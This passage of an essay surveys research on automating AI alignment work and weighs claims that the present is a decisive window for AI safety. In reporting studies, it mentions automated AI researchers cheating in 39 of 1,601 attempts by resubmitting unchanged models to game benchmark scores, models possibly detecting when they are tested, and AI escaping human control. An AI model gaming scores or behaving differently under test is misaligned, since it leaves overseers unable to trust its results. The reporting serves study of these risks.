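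The plan could also fail if AI learns skills in an unlucky order. Cotra describes systems that are brilliant at making their successors learn faster but bad at everything else, including safety research. People would then know that crunch time had begun but get no useful help from AI until it was nearly over.

She thought the plan was more likely to fail because companies wouldn't move enough AI labour from improving AI to making it safe than because alignment was too difficult, which was the answer Wiblin had expected. When she spoke, in October 2025, no company had said what share of its AI labour it would move, and she expected rivals to put them all under tremendous pressure to keep improving AI. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might put the equivalent of only 100 on safety. That could be more than had worked on safety there before, but the other 99,900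 would be doing something else, and most of them would presumably be speeding up the technology that the 100 were trying to make safe.

A law could require companies to devote half their computing power to safety, but Cotra pointed out that somebody would have to decide what counts as safety research, and regulators lack the technical depth to do so. An agreement among the companies might break antitrust law. She would prefer each company to increase safety's share gradually, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes. She would also like the whole transition to take ten or twenty years instead of one.

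Cotra wants people to specialise now in the work that AI will be worst at during crunch time. Her clearest example is physical preparation, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines against engineered diseases. An AI might quickly design an excellent mask, but people would still have to build the factory to produce it.

Funders also have work that takes a long time. Cotra thought Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) might one day need to spend billions of dollars on AI labour very quickly. Its grants usually started with a junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval, a process too slow for spending a billion dollars in a month. Computing power might also have become too expensive by then, or the leading company might have stopped selling its best models. Owning chips or chip shares would help with the price, but not with access to the models. Cotra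 guessed that competition would keep the best models on sale, at least early in crunch time.

None of these examples is alignment research. Much alignment research resembles ordinary machine learning research, and Cotra expects AI to be good at it early on.

### Work that people can check

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines which alignment research is easy to hand over to AI systems. His answer depends largely on how well people can tell good work from bad. People who can tell the difference can train an AI on their verdicts, or at least notice when it goes wrong. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge it.

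| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | By a score | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| "Normal science" | By experiments and predictions, sometimes with proofs | Finding out what part of a trained network does |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing | Deciding which dangers a safety plan must cover |

Carlsmith is optimistic about handing over research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, because scientists have a good record of judging such work. He is much less optimistic about conceptual research, because philosophers and futurists disagree for decades without resolution. Theoretical work can still be checkable. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because it made predictions that astronomers could test. By the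 same standard, the proofs about logical induction would be easy to hand over now that machines can write and check proofs, but it would be harder to hand over the question of whether logical induction matters for safety.

He thinks people could automate the experimental work first, then use it to improve their methods for judging the rest. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of trials in which two AIs debate a question and a weaker judge decides which is right. Where the experimenters already know the answer, they can see when debate helps or misleads the judge. They might then trust the better versions of debate on questions whose answers nobody can look up.

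Carlsmith's intermediate goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build one without major conceptual breakthroughs, though he assumes that safe superintelligence will need some. If he is right, human theorists can leave much of the hardest conceptual work for later. He also admits that conceptual research might be easy to automate, since it doesn't have to wait for experiments, and he already finds AI models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

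Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about the parts of safety research that look easy to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even AI systems that do this research honestly could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable AI is aligned, because that would mean letting it act where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as its answers to honesty tests, and have to judge what the results imply. An automated tester also makes many small judgements about which behaviour to look for and how to interpret it.

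Researchers then have to combine the results into an overall verdict. Suppose ten experiments suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. But if there is a 2% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, such as that the system can't tell when it is being tested, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 2%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared mistakes to be more common when copies of one model do all the research. They also expect the remaining errors to be the ones people are worst at spotting, because developers train the models to produce work that people approve of.

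Capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, usually has better feedback than safety research. Jan Wehner forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. The exception is the search for better ways to do a model's initial training, which is limited more by computing power than by labour. He rated five areas of each field on seven factors, including the quality of feedback, the need for original insight and the dependence on computing power. On a ten-point scale of how much automation should speed up the work, capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

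Wehner spent about a week on the forecast, relied partly on chatbots' ratings, and stresses how uncertain it is. In his estimates, better feedback gives capabilities research an advantage of about 1.18 points, which is nearly the whole gap, and the other six factors roughly cancel out. If safety researchers could turn more of their problems into ones whose solutions can be scored, most of the gap would close.

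### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an attempt by researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley to automate alignment research on problems for which scores already exist. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, invented facts and giving in to users who try to trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each failure, five automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. These automated researchers read the literature, invented training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. Each attempt had about half an hour on one processor.

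Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. They scored a method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model from 60% to 80% on a benchmark counted as half. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which meant a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

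The AI researchers reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The AI cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150.

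Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't direct, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The AI had about 150 scored attempts at each failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the AI had little to beat. The experiment shows that an automated search can outdo a person's untested first idea, but not that the AI is a better researcher than a person who can also run experiments.

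In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit didn't measure the many other things that can go wrong with a model.

Chen and colleagues also caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. They don't report any of the cheating methods as a success, but they warn that the AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

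### Two rejected papers

The same model did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave the central question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and access to processors for experiments. Each paper's authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

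They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper about the personas that language models adopt scored 2, and the one about detecting when a model is given unfamiliar data scored 1. Before the runs, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median answer was 30%.

The agents did all the engineering, which most of the collaborators hadn't expected. They ran hundreds of experiments and proposed hypotheses similar to the ones the human researchers had started with, but they gave up on their best ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a handful of statistics, found that none worked, and concluded that no such statistic could. Both stopped with more than half their credit unspent.

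The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One noted, for example, that the failure of six statistics doesn't prove that every statistic would fail. The agents needed to start again, but they added caveats instead.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who led the project with others, have argued elsewhere that AI will change the world slowly. Kirgis and colleagues made it easier to check for bias by publishing the reviews and most of the records, and by repeating one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways.

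The two experiments fit Carlsmith's division quite well. Claude Opus 4.8 could improve a metric that people had chosen, but it couldn't yet decide what evidence would answer an open question. However, both papers reported experiments on existing models, which Carlsmith would count as normal science. He is optimistic about automating this kind of research, but the rejections suggest that automation is still some way off, even where experiments can test the results.

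### Adding or multiplying

Even if AI does nearly all the work, early human research could still matter a great deal. In a 2025 forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel contrasts two simple models. In the additive model, alignment needs a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. If people contribute 10 units and AI contributes 1,000, then 10% more human work raises the total by 0.1%. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, and the total is the product of their understanding and the AI's abilities. Then 10% more human understanding raises the total by 10%, however fast the AI becomes.

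The deferral calculation is additive, since it treats a month of human work as interchangeable with six days of work with the tools. If the multiplicative model is right, a person who waits for the tools may not know what to ask for, or how to tell whether the answer is good. One reader of the post said this matched his experience. He found language models useful only when he asked about something he almost knew already, because he could then recognise a wrong answer.

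Another commenter doubted that human expertise would limit progress for long. He thought people would mostly be unable to use the most powerful AI because they couldn't supervise it safely. Better oversight, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, would then help more than subject expertise, and would help with everyone's problems at once. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that nobody has a scientific way to estimate how likely a given AI is to cause a catastrophe, so nobody can say how much safer a method of oversight makes it. He thinks people need the kind of fundamental research that the commenter wanted to put second to find out.

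The thread also contains a sensible list of what to work on before crunch time. The list includes oversight, which people need before they can safely use AI to do research, and problems where AI will speed up progress only a little, such as policy and very conceptual questions. It also includes problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones that AI can solve quickly. MIRI's search for precise definitions was this kind of work.

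An experiment by Chen and colleagues offers some evidence on the two models. They started 30 new runs from the human researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the AI chose its own direction. The results were about the same, so for problems with a clear score, a person's suggestion about where to begin seems to add little to the AI's results and doesn't seem to multiply them.

But both sets of runs drew on published human research. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review in a test on flattery, the AI achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, down from 29.4%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, earlier human research made the AI about 40% more effective, so its effect is more like multiplying the AI's progress than adding a fixed amount to it.

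### If carrying out research becomes cheap

David Africa, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, argues that as AI makes research easier to carry out, choosing its direction becomes more valuable. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) divides alignment research into four categories. He expected AI to take over nearly all clearly specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, and to make fast progress on open-ended technical problems. He thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement within 18 months in the other two categories, which are turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which directions deserve effort.

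His main evidence is where his own team gets stuck. Researchers on three of its five agendas said they had not yet found the right precise questions. AI can suggest twenty ways to define deception, but somebody still has to know which one captures the danger. He expected AI to make this kind of work perhaps twice as productive. So he wants funders to stop paying for people who mainly run experiments and to spend more on senior researchers with good judgement.

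Kirgis and colleagues' results fit this well, since their agents did the engineering but failed on judgement. But the results aren't independent support, because Africa is a co-author and reviewed one of the two papers. He also said the numerical evidence on AI's ability to make questions precise was thin.

Choosing projects well can also matter less when a team can run more of them. Suppose one in five research ideas is worthwhile, but someone with better judgement picks a worthwhile one three times in ten. If a team can run only one project, better judgement raises its chance of success from 20% to 30%. If it can run ten, the chance of at least one success rises only from 89% to 97%. But where each success adds something new, better judgement still increases the number of good results by half, from two to three on average in ten projects.

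The team also has to recognise its successes, and this gets harder as the number of attempts grows. Suppose AI researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which ten really work, and the test approves all ten along with 5% of the rest. About 50 of the 60 approved ideas are then useless. If a stricter test approves only 0.5% of the bad ideas, about five useless ones get through and two-thirds of the approved ideas work. The case for setting standards of evidence early is therefore stronger than the case for picking the most promising projects. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in practice, when the AI researchers worked towards a single benchmark and made improvements that did not generalise.

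It is less clear that people will keep either job for long. The best evidence that they won't is that human ideas gave the automated researchers no advantage, even though the people who supplied them had published on the failures being studied. Supplying ideas was a narrow kind of direction, because people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks. But some of the judgement Africa thinks AI lacks is also of this kind, because it involves choices within an open-ended technical problem.

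The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment are a second sign. If they can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can train AI researchers on their verdicts, and the AI researchers' judgement may improve quickly. Nobody knows yet whether they can, because both papers in the experiment were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Africa himself thought research taste might turn out to be mostly a matter of searching through possibilities, in which case AI could acquire it suddenly. If Lifland and colleagues are right about a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, this could happen before his 18 months end.

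Even then, the agendas that people publish now could still influence the field after people no longer control it, because AI systems that do research read them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the systems' methods for reducing flattery built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. But on two other failures, the systems switched to a different type of training when it scored better. For questions that have no score, such as which dangers to study, they would have no equally simple signal to switch.

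## How sceptical to be of claims that this moment is special

People have often thought that their own time was decisive. This is a reason for caution now, when AI systems may soon take over most safety research and every year before then can look like the last chance to influence it. In the third century BC, the minister Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals at once, calling it "the one moment in ten thousand ages". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, gives this as an example of how easily people overrate the events around them. Qin did unify China in 221 BC, so Li Si had a point, but the dynasty fell about 15 years later.

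### One century in a million

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the next few centuries would be the most dangerous and decisive in human history. Some people believe this because new weapons and technologies could destroy humanity before it learns to handle them. Others expect whoever controls the first superintelligent AI to fix the world's values permanently. MacAskill first questioned the idea in a September 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Many people he knew thought there was more than a 30% chance that this is the most influential century.

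He measures how influential a time is by how much good someone can expect to do by spending resources directly then, rather than investing them for later. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential in this sense.

His main argument has three premises:

1. Before anyone looks at the evidence, it is extremely unlikely that the present is the most influential time.
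2. People who conclude that it is have probably made a mistake in their reasoning.
3. The evidence isn't strong enough to overcome these two problems.

For the first premise, he supposes that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, roughly until the last stars form. That alone gives an expected future of 100 million years, or a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is ours is one in a million.

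A chance of one in a million means odds of 1 to 999,999, while a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. To get from one to the other, a person needs evidence that is

999,999 / 9 ≈ 111,000

times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. By MacAskill's reckoning, a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides evidence about three times likelier. Statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive, but here it would raise the chance only to about 1 in 10,000.

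MacAskill explains the second premise with a pack of cards. Every order is equally unlikely after a good shuffle, but if the cards come out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, someone who seems to be living at the most important moment ever should suspect their own reasoning. The present is more vivid than the past or future, and people have exaggerated the dangers of new technologies before, including trains and bicycles. He adds that he would like the world to do more to prevent extinction, which gives him a motive to overstate the risk.

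He also estimates how often people who were not at the hinge would have impressive-looking evidence that they were. If such evidence had appeared in only one of the past hundred centuries, the chance would be about 1%. He considers this a low estimate, since people could have felt they were at the hinge during the rise of Christianity or Islam, the Reformation, or the world wars. Evidence that appears 1% of the time when a claim is false can be at most 100 times more likely when the claim is true.

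### Which prior?

Ord's main disagreement was with the one-in-a-million figure. Once extinction or a permanent lock-in of values happens, nothing similar can happen later, so early centuries are more likely to contain such an event than late ones. Ord suggested using Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that hasn't happened in n periods a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century would be 1 in 2,002.

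He preferred to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the starting chance that this moment is special to about 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different rule. To move from 5% to 10%, a person needs only evidence that is about twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. The first person ever to live would have to give even odds to being the strongest person of all time, even if she knew that billions would follow her. The result also depends on whether the count begins with the first humans, the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where one event rules out later ones or where nobody knows how many people will follow. He also objected that MacAskill's own prior makes extinction in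 the next century almost impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence about weapons.

Ord was estimating the chance that a decisive event will happen this century, while MacAskill was estimating the chance that this is the best time to do good. These can differ because a century could contain a decisive event even if nobody living in it could change the outcome.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen found a further problem with the one in a million. As Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out, the prior should be the average of 1/N, where N is the number of centuries to come, and not 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million centuries remain, counting this one. The average is about 900,000 centuries, which would suggest a prior of one in 900,000. But if this century is the last, it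 is automatically the most influential of those remaining. The correct figure is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.1,

or one in ten. A reader of Mogensen's paper who made his own estimate of N put the prior at just under 1%.

MacAskill had already clarified in March 2020 that he meant a narrower claim, that this is the most influential century and an enormous future lies ahead. A short future would make that claim false, so Mogensen's correction doesn't support it. But Mogensen thinks the narrower claim is a strange reading of Parfit. Anyone who knew it was true would know that humanity will survive this century, and could stop worrying about extinction. Parfit thought the period was decisive because humanity might not survive it.

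There is also reason to doubt that high risk makes the present special. Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism about the risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, unless the danger is temporary. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, forever. It can expect to survive four centuries, and eliminating only this century's risk would raise that to five. But if the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, eliminating this century's risk raises the expected number from 800 centuries to 1,000. Thorstad thinks the danger is probably not temporary in this way.

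### Shaping an agenda as an investment

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, starts from an educated European in 1600, who knew nothing of most threats to humanity, believed in witches and thought women had a lower moral standing than men. Such a person would have done better to pass resources on to people today. Knowledge has kept growing, so people today should likewise expect their successors to do more good with the same resources.

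Mogensen finds it surprising that influence should grow over time, because earlier people affect what later people can do, and never the reverse. The trend appears only because MacAskill leaves out what earlier people achieved through later ones, calling it investment. He counts time spent increasing the number of altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. Mogensen can find no principle that separates the two.

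Shaping a research agenda looks more like investment than direct spending, because it aims to make later people's work more useful. In his 2019 post, MacAskill listed movement-building among the things people should do if they expect a more influential time to come. Someone certain that the 22nd century would be the decisive one could therefore accept his whole argument and still have wanted to steer AI safety in 2015.

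### One year in thirty

MacAskill also concedes that nobody can pass resources to every future century, so the present need only be compared with times that today's resources can reach, perhaps the next thousand years. He still thinks today is unlikely to be the best of them. But a thousand years is only ten centuries, so if each has an equal chance, the prior for this one is one in ten.

A research field has fewer times to compare, because safety researchers can leave a problem to their successors only until advanced AI arrives. If that is 30 years away, and one of those years is the best for influencing the agenda, then without other information the chance that it is this year is one in thirty. The table shows how many times more likely the evidence has to be if the claim is true than if it is false.

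| Prior chance | To reach 10% | To reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 111,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One in twenty (Ord) | 2.1 | 19 |
| One in thirty (a research field) | 3.2 | 29 |

If the prior probability that this year is special is one in thirty, evidence no stronger than an ordinary medical trial is enough to raise it to 10%. Reaching even odds takes evidence that is 29 times likelier if the year is special than if it isn't. That is a demanding standard, but ordinary facts about a field could meet it, such as how many people work in it and whether anyone has started to fund it. If three years in thirty are special, evidence nine times likelier is enough for even odds.

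Early years may also deserve a higher prior than late ones, for the same reason that early balls have more effect in Pólya's urn. Ord's rule would do this, but it is fully open to MacAskill's objection about starting dates. Under the rule, the chance that the field's direction would be settled in 2015 was 1 in 17 if the count starts in 2000, when MIRI began under another name, and 1 in 3 if it starts with Bostrom's book in 2014.

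### People who gain from urgency

A claim that this moment is special is weaker evidence the more often people would make it even if it were false. Suppose that, before anyone makes the claim, the chance that it is true is one in thirty. A disinterested expert might make the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. She is eight times as likely to make it when it is true, so hearing it from her raises the chance to 22%. A fundraiser might make the claim 95% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. He is only about 1.6 times as likely to make it when it is true, so hearing it from him raises the chance to about 5%.

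In 2019 a former MIRI researcher made a similar complaint about predictions that human-level AI would arrive soon, calling them a scam. She argued that people get money and attention for saying that AI is close. She also objected to the custom of keeping the reasons for short timelines private in case they helped someone build the technology, since outsiders then have to take the conclusion on trust. A commenter extended the criticism to universities and think tanks, arguing that describing a technology as having great opportunities and great risks helps people sell advice about it.

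Other commenters objected to the word "scam", which suggests deliberate fraud, when the critic was mostly describing unconscious bias. One said that most people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits and had not taken their estimates from industry. He also thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. Another commenter said that many AI researchers favoured long timelines because earlier bursts of hype had ended in lost funding and they feared for the field's credibility.

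So far, the people accused of hype have been more accurate than their critics. Six years later, one of the sceptics in the discussion wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects and that its boosters had been broadly right in 2019. Todd found that company leaders, who have the most to gain from optimism, also forecast recent progress better than superforecasters did. Having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false, and insiders may know more than outsiders.

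A claim that this moment is special deserves little weight in itself, and more when outsiders can check the reasons for it. Soares was raising money when he wrote "Why Now Matters", but anyone could verify that almost nobody was working on AI safety. It was harder to verify that MIRI had the right agenda.

### What a false alarm costs

Hanson feared that early alarms would make people ignore later ones, and Cotton-Barratt had a similar worry about work that prepares for AI arriving early. If that work becomes too prominent and the people doing it seem sure that AI is coming soon, they will look silly when it doesn't arrive. It could then be harder to interest people in AI that comes later. Cotton-Barratt thought the danger was manageable, and advocates can reduce it by stating probabilities instead of deadlines.

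People who believe a false alarm can also waste effort by rushing into the kind of premature research that Ord warned about.

Neither cost means that people should wait until they are sure. Suppose that acting on a real window gains G and acting on an imaginary one costs C. If p is the chance that the window is real, acting is worthwhile when

p × G > (1 − p) × C.

If acting on a false alarm does a fifth as much harm as acting on a true one does good, acting is worthwhile only when the probability that the window is real is above one in six. If that probability starts at one in thirty, raising it to one in six takes evidence that is about six times as likely to appear if the window is real as if it isn't.

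The calculation changes when people raise the alarm repeatedly. If each false alarm loses a fifth of the remaining audience, about half is left after three.

### Five questions

A general prior can't distinguish a good claim about a window from a bad one. These questions help to do so:

1. What closes the window?
2. By when?
3. What would show that it had closed?
4. Does it concern the direction of research, or politics?
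5. Who gains if people believe the claim?

The first question distinguishes a window of opportunity from ordinary urgency. Cotra describes a crunch time with a clear end, the point at which AI escapes human control. Dalrymple warns that time to prepare is running out, which also answers the question, but less precisely.

A date and an observable result let people check the claim afterwards. Without them, an advocate can always say that the window is about to close. The fourth question matters because a chance to pass a law is little indication of whether researchers will still be able to change what they study. The last question helps readers decide how much independent evidence to ask for.

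Three claims from 2026 show how the test works. Early in the year, an investor wrote that AI safety had about twelve months left before the leading AI companies sold shares to the public. In early summer, the director of a French think tank argued that the main obstacle to safety was a lack of political will rather than a lack of research. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

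| Question | Twelve months before flotation | Political will | OpenAI's policy window |
|---|---|---|---|
| What closes it? | Pressure from shareholders once OpenAI and Anthropic are listed | Fading attention, then a catastrophe | AI outpacing the institutions that govern it |
| By when? | About March 2027 | No date, but catastrophe may be a few years away | No date, but Congress should act before it adjourns |
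| What would show it? | The flotations are easy to observe, the loss of influence less so | Not stated | Not stated |
| Research or politics? | Contracts, certification and liability | Politics | Politics |
| Who gains? | An investor who writes about AI gains readers | Organisations that lobby on AI risk, including the author's | A company that would help write the rules |

### Twelve months before flotation

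The investor gives the clearest date, but he is less sure of the event it depends on. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to go public within 6 to 18 months, so his window might have closed by September 2026 or stay open until September 2027. When a reader asked for an official source on the IPOs, another reader replied that neither company had announced a date.

He argues that safety researchers have influence mainly because companies need them, and that they will lose it as AI learns to do their work. He expects that once companies answer to thousands of shareholders, they will keep working on safety only if it helps sell the product. He therefore wants people to write safety requirements into the certificates that business customers demand, the service agreements they sign, and the rules on who pays when an AI system fails.

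Going public may not be the turning point the investor expects. Google's parent company has had public shareholders for more than twenty years, and Google DeepMind still publishes safety research. The investor attributes this exception to Google's antitrust troubles and the value of its brand, but a newly listed OpenAI would also have a brand to protect. One reader thought the balance of power would shift only when AI could replace the companies' best capabilities researchers, by which time a stock market listing would be a minor concern.

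The investor also wrote that almost everything restraining the companies, apart from computing power, was dead or expiring. This looks exaggerated after the break-in at Hugging Face. In September Lehane called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on AI auditors. OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of these bills, but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. But OpenAI was still private then, and the investor's prediction is about how it will behave once it is public.

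### Two political windows

Lehane says that policymakers have a closing window in which to establish lasting safeguards. He borrows the idea from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a limited period in which advanced AI can help defenders secure their systems before powerful attack tools become widespread. The spread of those tools is identifiable, but it is much harder to tell when AI has outpaced a government and Lehane's window has closed.

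The only deadline in Lehane's post is the adjournment of Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. But a new Congress starts on the same day and can take up the same proposals. The delay could still be harmful if AI advances quickly.

OpenAI has reasons both to oppose and to support the rules. They would bind the company, make it report some of its own failures, and spare smaller rivals, because they would apply only to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems. But a single national standard is probably easier for a large company to follow than many state laws, and the post appeared two months after the break-in. Lehane's support for regulation is better evidence that the company expects regulation than that the opportunity will disappear.

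The think tank director discloses his own interest and tells readers to discount his claims accordingly. He thinks companies already know of many useful safety measures that they don't adopt. He cites Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, who tentatively estimated that a strong international agreement could cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to about 7%. Greenblatt has since reduced his estimate of the benefit.

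The director thinks that the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June opened a brief window of attention. Yet his own figures suggest that the attention is growing. He counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, with the number doubling about every five and a half months. If that continued, they would be a majority of the 535 members in

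5.5 × log₂(268/40) ≈ 15 months,

or by the autumn of 2027. Such growth may well stop sooner, and he thinks only about three members have a thorough grasp of the problem. Still, rising interest makes it easier to find an audience later.

His argument about lead time is more convincing. He cites research in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation, one of the most effective methods of persuasion known, shifted people's attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. Politicians have to hear the same message many times from independent sources before they act. If each round of persuasion builds on the last, political work has some of the serial depth that Ord described for research, and advocates can't make up for a late start by holding all their meetings in one month.

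He also warns against relying on a crisis to persuade people, because they will act on one only if they already know what it means and what to do about it. The July break-in, which came soon afterwards, may have done more to change OpenAI's position in two months than years of meetings with officials had, which supports waiting for events. But OpenAI could endorse the California bills only because other people had drafted them before the break-in.

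### A window for research

All three claims concern laws, contracts or public attention, so they give little reason to rush the choice of technical problems to study. The director goes further, saying that more research is not what the field most needs, although he doesn't want research to stop.

In a 2025 paper, researchers from several AI laboratories called the readable reasoning of current models a fragile opportunity for safety. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice a harmful plan. Ord told Wiblin that this was an extraordinary and unexpected advantage. He thought research that made models much more capable but made their reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done.

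This window closes at a definite point, when companies adopt training methods that leave no readable reasoning. Researchers can test whether that has happened by checking whether they can still tell from a model's written reasoning how it reached its answer. Nobody can say when the window will close, because that depends on which methods researchers develop and whether companies use them.
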